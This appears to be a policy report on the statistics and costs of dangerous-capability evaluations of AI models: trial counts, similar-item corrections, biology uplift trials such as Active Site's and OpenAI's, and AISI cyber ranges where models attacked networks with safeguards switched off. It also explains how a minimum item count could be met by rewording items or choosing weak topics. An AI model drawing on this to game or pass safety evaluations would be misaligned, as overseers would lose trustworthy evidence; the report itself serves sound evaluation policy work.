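In Miller's example of items that range evenly from impossible to trivial, the between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. Compared with one trial per item, two trials cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five-ninths. More trials can't cut it by more than two-thirds. A test with 40 items and five trials of each yields 200 answers, but it is only as precise as a test with about 86 items and one trial of each. With unlimited trials, the 40-item test would be as precise as a test with 120 items and one trial of each.

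At a score of 50%, a developer that treated those 200 answers as independent would report a margin of about 7 points either way, but the correct margin is about 11. Miller therefore advises computing one average per item and calculating the uncertainty from those averages.

Repeating an item is as informative as adding a new one if every item is equally hard for the model, but it adds nothing if the model always solves some items and always fails the rest. A cyber range is a single item, so even a thousand runs would not show how much the result would change on a different network.

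Miller warns against making answers more consistent by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its output is. The model may then always get right an item that it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the between-item variance, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating items can no longer reduce the variance. Lowering the temperature may also change the average score.

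Repeated trials reduce the number of items needed by more when two models answer the same items. Suppose their success rates across the items have a correlation of 0.5, as in another of Miller's examples. Half of the between-item variance in the difference cancels out. (Miller's text puts the reduction at a third, but the formula gives a half.) Under these assumptions, detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 118 shared items with five trials each, compared with 388 items per model with separate sets and single trials. Even with unlimited trials, it would take about 66 shared items. A regulator that accepted such a design would need to see the results item by item, because the benefit of sharing items disappears if different items are hard for the two models.

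### Similar items count for less

Test writers often produce several versions of the same question, or several questions about the same procedure. If a model can answer one, it can probably answer the others, so each additional version carries less information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Three hundred items in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1, have a design effect of 1.9 and are equivalent to about 158 independent items. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 55. Forty items made up of ten questions in four wordings each, with a correlation of 0.8, have an effective sample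 size of about 12.

Well-known benchmarks lose as much precision because their questions are related. Miller tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. DROP is therefore about as precise as a thousand independent questions. MGSM has 2,500 questions, made by translating 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, and is about as precise as 700 independent questions.

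The design effect is an approximation, and Kaur advises against simply putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact upper bound. A developer should report both the exact bound for the actual count and a second bound from a statistical model that allows for the similarity.

Testers must also say what they counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate that the rate per prompt was probably between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate among the 1,640 responses because Anthropic did not say how many responses to those four prompts were bad.

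If a rule required 300 items without mentioning similarity, a developer could easily meet it by rewording 30. To get an effective sample size of 299 from families of ten items with a correlation of 0.1, a developer needs about 570 items. The correlation is unknown until some model has been tested, so the regulator would have to assume a value in advance or check the effective size afterwards.

### From the cost of a mistake to a sample size

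The confidence levels so far are conventions. Kaur instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad a false negative would be. Suppose a regulator believes releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. It should then allow release only if the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. If the regulator started with even odds, a clean test has to shift them by a factor of 100.

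How many trials that takes depends on how often a dangerous model would reveal itself. Kaur compares a dangerous model that produces harmful outputs at a given rate with an acceptable one that does so half as often. If p is the dangerous model's rate and F is the required shift in the odds, then:

n = ln(F) / ln[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]

The numbers of clean, independent trials are:

| Shift in the odds towards safety | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
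|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The rate affects the requirement far more than the regulator's priorities do. If the regulator considered a false negative 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the requirement at a rate of 1 in 100 would rise from 915 to 1,372, an increase of only about 50%. A rate ten times lower would multiply the requirement by ten. Requirements fall by about half if the acceptable model is defined as one that never produces a harmful output.

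The weak point of using this method as a regulatory rule is the starting odds, because neither the developer nor the regulator could prove what they should be. A developer would argue that its model is probably safe, and if the regulator accepted a 10% chance of danger instead of even odds, the required number of trials would drop from 915 to 478. The regulator could avoid the argument by setting the same starting odds for everyone, but the minimum number of trials would then again be partly a convention.

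No practical test is large enough for very rare behaviours. Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent trials and shows that, below a rate of about 1 in 72,000, even a clean result cannot shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or nuclear weapons is that rare, since those rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured. Expert-written items are much scarcer than automatic prompts. With 1,000 independent items, a clean result can achieve the hundredfold shift only for rates of about 1% or higher.

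Kaur compared these requirements with the sizes of eight widely used safety benchmarks, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. If the behaviour never appeared in testing, seven of the benchmarks would be large enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1%, but none could show that it is below 0.1%. The calculation assumes that prompts are independent, so the true bounds are somewhat weaker. It still suggests that a minimum of a few hundred items would be realistic for fairly common behaviours.

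More thorough tests can provide equally strong evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a team of experts spends days trying to get dangerous help out of a model, in a campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Testers first have to measure those percentages on reference models whose abilities are already known. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if the experts sent a hundred messages, because each message depended on the replies to earlier ones. Testers learn very little from a failed campaign if that kind of campaign succeeds against nearly every model, acceptable or dangerous.

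Kaur proposes a reporting template that developers would fill in for each category of harm. They would report the unit of a trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation between similar prompts, and the upper bound. They must also state the minimum detectable effect they chose before the test, the power to detect it, and how serious they assume a mistake would be. For a category that may be too rare to test, they would say so and name the other evidence they rely on.

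Developers already have most of this information when they finish a test. But Kaur reviewed nine company reports from 2023 to 2025 and found only one result reported with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none reported with the correlation. A regulator could require the template without setting a minimum, and would then learn which minimums developers could meet.

### What twelve successes in twelve runs prove

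GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, but that result is hard to interpret. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, also broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

If a model succeeds in all n trials, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 0.05^(1/n). That is 78% for 12 out of 12 and 76% for 11 out of 11. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's bound to 66%. The exact rate is uncertain, since a model that fails one time in five would succeed in 12 trials in a row about 7% of the time. However, the claim that the model has the capability does not depend on the exact rate.

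A much weaker result, three successes in 12 runs, would have been enough to show with 95% confidence that a model's success rate on this range is above 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a success. A minimum number of trials is therefore pointless when a developer accepts that its model has the capability, and a sensible rule would apply only to null results.

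The bounds apply to success under the conditions of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the public versions. No security team monitored the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. More runs could not have corrected the mistake, because it would have affected every run. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the models as having started from an assumed foothold, and that the next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately. The 78% is therefore a lower bound for an attacker who already has a foothold in this network.

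Running a trial on an existing range takes far fewer resources than building a new range. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If failed runs cost about the same, 299 runs would cost roughly $50,000. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. At that pace, a team building one range at a time would need almost 25 years to produce 59. A minimum for agent tasks could realistically require many runs, but only on a few different ranges.

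### What a "true rate" refers to

All of these formulas estimate a true rate and treat the items as a random sample from a larger collection, which Miller acknowledges is hypothetical, infinite and unseen. This assumption causes few problems for a benchmark of school mathematics, since it is easy to imagine where more questions of the same kind would come from. It is harder to say what a set of forty virology questions is a sample of. The experts wrote the questions that occurred to them, kept the ones whose answers they could mark, and probably left out some that seemed too dangerous to write down.

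If the question writers dropped questions that existing models could answer, to keep the test hard, the score partly depends on how strictly they filtered. A model that scores 30% might know 30% of what a weapon builder needs, or it might know 80% if the test leaves out the easy parts. More questions from the same writers would make the score more precise, but it would still be unclear how much of the needed knowledge the model has.

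Kaur argues that a clean result on test items places no upper limit on the rate in real use unless there is some reason to think the items resemble real requests. A model might fail on everything in the test and succeed on a kind of request that the test's writers never thought of. When Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers ask.

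An average success rate may be the wrong measure even when the sample is perfect. An attacker breaking into companies can choose the targets that the model handles best, so a model that always succeeds against one network in ten is dangerous despite an average of 10%. Building a biological weapon requires completing every one of many steps, so a model that averages 90% may be of little use if it fails at the hardest step. In both cases, the results for each group of items matter more than the overall average, so each group needs enough items of its own. A test with 300 items spread evenly over ten steps has only 30 per step, and a model that fails all 30 could still have a true success rate of up to 9.5% on that step.

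A regulator could give the true rate a definite meaning by requiring developers to first describe the collection of items that the test is drawn from. Experts would list the steps in an attack and the kinds of problem that arise at each, write more items than the test needs, and draw the test from them at random. The formulas would then apply exactly to that collection, and critics could dispute whether the list was complete. Without this requirement, a developer could meet a 299-item minimum using only questions on the topics on which its model performs worst.

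## What happened when a biology trial fixed its detectable effect in advance?

In 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, planned an uplift trial much as a strict rule would require. It chose the effect it wanted to detect, calculated how many people it would need, and registered the plan before participants started work. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had assumed, so the trial was still underpowered, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

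The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. From June to August, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them and gave them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet, and firewalls blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of.

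The trial had five tasks: handling very small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring genetic material. The instructions gave the goals but not the methods. Participants also had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The researchers had agreed to judge the trial by its primary outcome, which was success at all three core tasks: cells, DNA and virus. Anyone who fails one of these cannot make a virus from scratch. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

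### The assumption that failed

The researchers based their power analysis on pilot simulations. They assumed that, with only the internet, 53% of people would succeed at growing cells, 58.5% at assembling DNA and 42% at producing the virus. If the tasks were unrelated, about 13% would succeed at all three. The researchers expected people who could grow cells to be more likely to produce the virus, which raised the figure to 18.8%. They estimated that 40.4% of the AI group would succeed at all three. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement, would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

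These assumptions implied about 45 successes across the two groups, but there were only nine. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

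The assumption about cells was nearly right, since 55% of the internet group succeeded. The other two assumptions were far too high, as only 18% of the group assembled DNA and 12% produced the virus.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 means a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%. The trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, a rise to about 17.5%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate, to 13.2%, with 90% power would have required about 350 people per group. The 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues propose would have required about 440.

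Better advice might not have prevented the mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's outcome before the results were known. The survey came too late to influence the design, but the forecasts show how much the required sample size depends on whom the planner asks. The table gives the sample size required for each pair of success rates, using the trial's statistical test and 90% power.

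| Source of the success rates | Internet only | With AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's power analysis | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Median of virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 |
| Doubling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 349 |

The virologists know this kind of work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the true rates. A regulator reviewing the plan in June 2025 would have had little reason to reject an assumption of 18.8%, which is between the superforecasters' forecast of 8% and the virologists' 30%.

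### Percentage points or ratios

Whether the trial missed its target depends on how one expresses the effect. With 76 people per group and a base rate of 6.6%, it had a 90% chance of detecting a rise to about 23%. That is a rise of 17 percentage points, so by this measure the trial was more sensitive than planned, since the researchers had designed it to detect 21.6 points. As a ratio, however, it is a 3.5-fold increase, and they had planned for 2.1-fold. (Because successes were so rare, the team switched to an exact test before seeing which group was which, and that test needs a slightly larger effect.)

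The null result is equally ambiguous. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. If a rule let developers ignore differences under 10 points, this trial would pass an equivalence test and the developer could report that AI made no important difference, even though the same data are compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6.

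A limit in percentage points is easy to meet when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If the base rate were 1%, a model could make people nine times as likely to succeed and still stay within the 10-point limit. A limit expressed as a ratio avoids this problem, but testing it at low base rates requires a very large sample.

The trial was large enough to detect some alarming effects. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. Given that result, the forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Detecting the difference between 25% and 5% success with 90% power takes about 55 to 65 people per group, depending on the exact test. If a fivefold increase should trigger stronger safeguards, Active Site recruited enough people, but the trial was much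 less informative for a regulator who worries about a doubling.

### What the researchers concluded

After the trial, Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to try to make their estimates more precise. Their Bayesian model assumes that AI's effects on the different tasks are related, so the many successes at growing cells also inform the estimate for producing the virus. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

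From this, the researchers conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work but were associated with a modest benefit. They consider an average effect above 2.6-fold unlikely, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had the equipment and materials ready for them, practised the steps separately rather than as one project, and often used the models poorly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

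The pooled estimate is reasonable, but regulators should not base a decision on it alone. The researchers chose the model after the trial, from several they had fitted. The estimate also depends on how closely help with growing cells resembles help with the harder tasks. Active Site acknowledges in its plain summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

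### Pilots, mid-trial checks and graded outcomes

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the base rate, but a pilot has to be very large to help much. If the 76 people in the internet group had been a pilot, their five successes would have been consistent with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take between roughly 140 and 880 people per group. A pilot of ten people would have had an even chance of producing no successes. The team might have learned from it that 18.8% was too high, but not how many people to recruit.

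Another remedy is to recruit in stages. Staff would count successes in both groups combined, without learning which group they came from, and recruit more people if there were too few successes. Because nobody sees the difference between the groups, this hardly affects the risk of a false positive. The combined success rate in Active Site's trial was 5.9%, against a planned 30%. If the true effect were a doubling, the groups' success rates would be about 4% and 8%, and detecting that difference would take around 600 people per group.

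Active Site would have had trouble doing this, since all its participants started together and the laboratory had limited space. Running the trial in waves would make a check possible, but the later waves would then use newer models unless the developer kept the old ones available.

Graded outcomes look more promising than either. With 76 people per group, the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold improvement at growing cells, where about half the internet group succeeded. For the three core tasks together, the improvement had to be 3.5-fold to give the same chance of detection. A trial can therefore detect much smaller relative improvements in an outcome that about half of people reach than in one that hardly anyone reaches.

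Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and a statistical model of progress gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped, depending on the task. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. These analyses were exploratory, but a future trial could preregister a measure of progress as its main outcome.

The drawback of measuring partial progress is that regulators worry about attackers who finish. The AI group did better at every step of assembling DNA except the last, where slightly fewer of its members succeeded than in the other group. Help with the early steps may make no difference if an attacker has to finish, but the early lead could also mean that the same people would succeed with a few more weeks. If a rule accepted graded outcomes, experts would have to decide beforehand how much progress counts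 as dangerous.

Preregistration also has to leave room for sensible changes. During the trial, the team added an easier mark for moving on from the first task because so few people were passing it. After the trial, it lowered the passing mark for producing the virus because the supplied materials made the original one unrealistic. It did so before learning which group was which, so the change could not have favoured either result.

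Fixing the detectable effect in advance does not guarantee that a trial will reach its planned power. A rule that checked only the plan would have approved Active Site's trial and required nothing further when it produced only nine successes. It would also let developers justify smaller trials by assuming a high base rate. Detecting a doubling takes fewer than 100 people per group at a base rate of 18.8%, but 350 at 6.6%. The rule should therefore require developers to recalculate the detectable effect from the observed base rate, and state what happens if the trial falls short. A sensible default is not to count a null result from such a trial as evidence of safety until the developer extends the trial or shows that the upper end of the confidence interval is acceptable.

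### The dispute over OpenAI's threshold

A sample size also means little without a significance threshold, as an earlier trial showed. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group used GPT-4, and the rest used only the internet. Everyone did five written research tasks. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher.

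OpenAI compared the groups separately for each task, each measure and each kind of participant, and applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant, and the company reported "at most a mild uplift". It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called the footnote "extremely dubious". He argued that the correction protects against searching many comparisons for a chance result, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He also objected that groups of 25 were too small to justify reassurance. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also thought OpenAI's conclusion might overstate its results.

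Correcting for multiple comparisons substantially raised the smallest effect the study could detect. With 25 people per group and a one-sided 5% threshold, a test has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Five tasks, five measures and two kinds of participant give 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1% and raise the detectable difference to about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI wrote that the study could detect only very large effects, and it raised the same concern about false negatives that Vaccaro and colleagues later did.

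Some of Marcus's evidence is weaker than he suggests. He cites the four of 25 experts with GPT-4 who reached a high score on one task, compared with one of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour would arise by chance about 17% of the time. He also compares the experts' improvement on all five tasks to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But coin tosses are independent, whereas the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include the abler experts, it would have led on every one. He is right, though, to propose a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test.

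Active Site's team did not correct for testing several secondary outcomes, reasoning that each task measured a distinct skill. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. The difference was significant at the 5% level (P = 0.025), but would not have been after a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks. Two developers could run identical trials and report opposite findings unless the rule fixes the main outcome and its threshold.

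OpenAI also tried to keep its study small for security reasons, because every participant learned something about biological threats and each repetition would expose a new group. It vetted participants for the same reason. Active Site's harmless substitute tasks largely avoid this problem, so a rule requiring hundreds of participants would work better with tasks like these than with questions about real weapons.

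### Which sample sizes are practicable?

Most laboratory trials before Active Site's had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Three of five novices with an OpenAI model completed a routine procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of five with only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. With one success in the internet group, the result would have been statistically significant only if all five novices with the model had succeeded.

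Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude from this experience that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather observe closely how people use the models and where they go wrong. They also recommend dividing a procedure into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing the previous one, so that the later steps still yield enough data.

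Their argument is persuasive for research into how AI helps people. Segments would have been useful in Active Site's trial, where only people who had succeeded with cells could try to produce the virus. The argument is less persuasive for decisions about safeguards, because although Romero-Severson and colleagues say regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer, a company with a capability threshold has to decide whether its model has crossed it. Differences between participants are also a reason to recruit more of them.

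Small trials have nevertheless influenced such decisions when they found an effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that uplift in Anthropic's own trials contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also say that earlier uplift studies had 8 to 10 participants.

Zhang and colleagues' own trial shows when a small sample can be enough. In it, 57 novices attempted tasks entirely on a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Ten of the participants answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. Comparing each person with themselves removes much of the variation between people. This would be harder to do in a laboratory, because someone who learned to grow cells with AI would keep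 that skill when trying without it. Ten people are also a narrow basis for conclusions about novices in general, however many questions they answer.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to about 33%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

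The 700 people needed to detect a doubling in Active Site's trial would therefore be an unusually large sample, though some trials of easier tasks have been that large. They would need about 109,000 hours of supervised laboratory work, compared with 24,000 for the 153 people in the actual trial. In an account published by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, one of the trial's authors writes that a team of four worked on it for more than a year, and considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost.

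### How quickly a trial goes out of date

Four new frontier models appeared while Active Site's trial was running, according to METR. The AI group received OpenAI's GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Since everyone in that group got them at the same time, the comparison between groups remained fair. But the result applies to a changing collection of models, so a developer could not use it to clear any one of them.

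Models can also change without notice. A cybersecurity practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available for the length of a trial, and a rule could require them to.

Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, when newer models were already available. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding participants back. Models' lab advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. Checking a new model's advice is much faster than running another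 trial, but it cannot show whether novices would follow the advice successfully.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If the internet group stayed at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per group to detect even the difference between 6.6% and 11%. Those forecasts could be too low if newer models give better advice, and a trial would need fewer people to detect a larger effect.

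METR's author proposes running trials about twice a year, each testing several models together, to show whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted in between. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, the author does not propose a trial for every model, since companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. If constant evidence became necessary, a continuous trial could keep recruiting people and add models as they came out. This would also ease the problem that undermined Active Site's power analysis, because each new internet-only participant would make the base rate more certain, as long as ordinary search tools did not change too much. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do once they have published a model's weights.

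## What does it cost to write and replace expert test items?

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR's author considers comparable to the cost of a leading set of biology questions. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting in virology, cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. These figures give a rough price per item, which can be used to estimate the cost of meeting any minimum number of items a regulator might set. Any company that trains frontier models can afford a few hundred biology questions. Several thousand would be expensive, and the company would have to buy new ones whenever its models mastered the old ones.

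### The price of a biology question

The full virology test has 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new AI model's results on part of it. METR's estimate therefore comes to about $1,430 per question. With 322 questions it would be about $1,240, so the exact count makes little difference. The table multiplies the higher price by the number of items needed to support each claim, assuming that every item is new and independent.

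| What the developer wants to show | Items | Cost of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 5%, with no successes | 59 | $84,000 |
| Score below 50%, when the true score is 40% | 153 | $220,000 |
| Success rate below 1%, with no successes | 299 | $430,000 |
| Score below 50%, when the true score is 45% | 617 | $880,000 |
| Success rate below 0.1%, with no successes | 2,995 | $4.3 million |
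| Success rate below 0.01%, with no successes | 29,956 | $43 million |

Each of the first four rows costs less than half as much as Active Site's trial. The fifth costs more than twice as much, and the last costs more than 20 times as much.

Some developers cannot use every question in a set. Beam's developer left out the 172 virology questions that require images. Meta also left out the image questions when it tested an open-weight model, and its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the text-only part as 101 questions. If only those 101 count, the virology test cost almost $4,000 per usable question and is large enough for only the first row of the table.

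The price of LAB-Bench is less certain. METR's figure of $2.9 million matches a two-year grant of $2,946,250 that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended for the nonprofit FutureHouse. The grant was for biology benchmarks in general, so the figure looks like a budget rather than a measured cost. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 1,912 tasks. If the grant had paid for a set of that size, each task would have cost about $1,540, close to the virology price.

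But many of the tasks in LABBench2 are variants of one another. A biologist wrote 20 templates, and a program expanded them into 400 tasks. Another 603 tasks cover only 201 figures and tables, each in three formats. Counting every template, figure and table once leaves 1,130 tasks and raises the price to about $2,600 per task. The price per independent item would be between the two prices, depending on how closely a model's results agree across variants.

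METR does not break down its estimates, which probably omit part of the cost of keeping a team of question writers together. SecureBio, which developed the virology test with the Center for AI Safety, also had a three-year, $4 million Open Philanthropy grant for general support, but it does other work too, so only some of that money can have gone to AI tests. However, a team that has already built its software and recruited its experts should be able to write the next hundred questions for less than the first hundred. Even so, $1,430 is more likely to be too low than too high for a large set, because experts are scarce.

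### Where the money goes

Experts who wrote and checked questions for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, earned about $100 an hour, according to *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). At that rate, $1,430 pays for about 14 hours of work. One person can write a question in less time than that, but several people work on each.

Laurent and colleagues hired people who had a PhD in biology or a related field, or were studying for one, to write questions about laboratory protocols. Each writer took a protocol, introduced an error that would unambiguously ruin the experiment, described the result and asked what had gone wrong. For questions about research papers, the writer had to make sure that no other source contained or contradicted the answer. Other contracted experts and the team's own scientists then checked the questions and sent them back for revision, often more than once.

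The developer also pays for drafts that fail review. If reviewers reject one draft in three, each accepted question costs 50% more than writing and reviewing a single draft.

A score means little without a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same questions. Experts got only 21.1% of the text-only virology questions right, so a model's score of 40% may sound low but is far above theirs. Baselines add a good deal to the cost of a test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records $37,000 for one study of how experts do on the virology test when working as a group, about 9% of METR's cost estimate for the whole test.

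*Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 existing human baselines and found that most were neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support firm comparisons between people and models. If a regulator required better baselines as well as more items, each item would also cost more.

Past some size, a test set is limited more by the number of experts available than by money. Fourteen experts wrote the 107 biosecurity tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), or about eight each. At that rate, a set of 2,995 items would need almost 400 experts. Each expert could write more, but the set would then reflect fewer people's ideas about what an attacker might ask.

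Government contracts suggest that few organisations can do this work. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent department, offered £950,000 for chemistry and biology questions, marking schemes, expert baselines and expert grading. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) records three bids, and the consultancy Deloitte won. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for a research partner, but that contract was worth £5 million and covered broader work, so it would have drawn more bidders anyway.

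The same suppliers write tests in more than one country. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists five American suppliers, including SecureBio and Deloitte's US consulting firm. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would also write biological tests for the European Commission. If several regulators introduced a minimum sample size at once, they and the developers would compete for the same few teams.

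NIST capped its five agreements at $3 million in total, and they can run for up to five years. At $1,430 per question, $3 million would buy about 2,100 questions, too few to show that a success rate is below 0.1%.

### Networks for a model to attack

Most of the money spent on cyber ranges goes on construction, as Zero Energy showed. In early 2025 the UK government bought two batches of ranges in separate awards. It paid the training company Hack The Box £590,500 for simulated critical infrastructure (DSIT, 2025) and the security firm SpecterOps £999,600 for simulated corporate networks (DSIT, 2025). Both suppliers had to show that every task was solvable, write software to grade it, and provide human baselines.

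The contract notices don't include the number of ranges the government bought. AISI later tested seven models on two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps quotes AISI thanking it for designing and building the ranges in that research, so the larger contract probably produced at least The Last Ones.

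A run costs very little by comparison. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley (2026) cites AISI's paper as reporting that the best run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took around ten hours. At $1.25 to the pound, the Hack The Box contract alone would pay for more than 9,000 such runs.

If each contract bought ten ranges, which is a generous assumption, each range would cost between £59,000 and £100,000. To show that its model could break into fewer than 5% of such networks, a developer would need 59 different ranges, at a total cost of £3.5 million to £5.9 million. Running the model five times on each, at the $168 per run that GPT-6.2 Astra cost on Zero Energy, would add about 1%.

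Making a range realistic is slow work. *SecRespond* (2026) tests whether AI agents can investigate a break-in, and its ranges were built in 12 stages, with human experts checking the important stages. The builders used real software flaws, attacked over the network instead of planting malicious files, and let the attack leave its own traces. A range can also become easier without anyone changing it, because once a flaw is well known, newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

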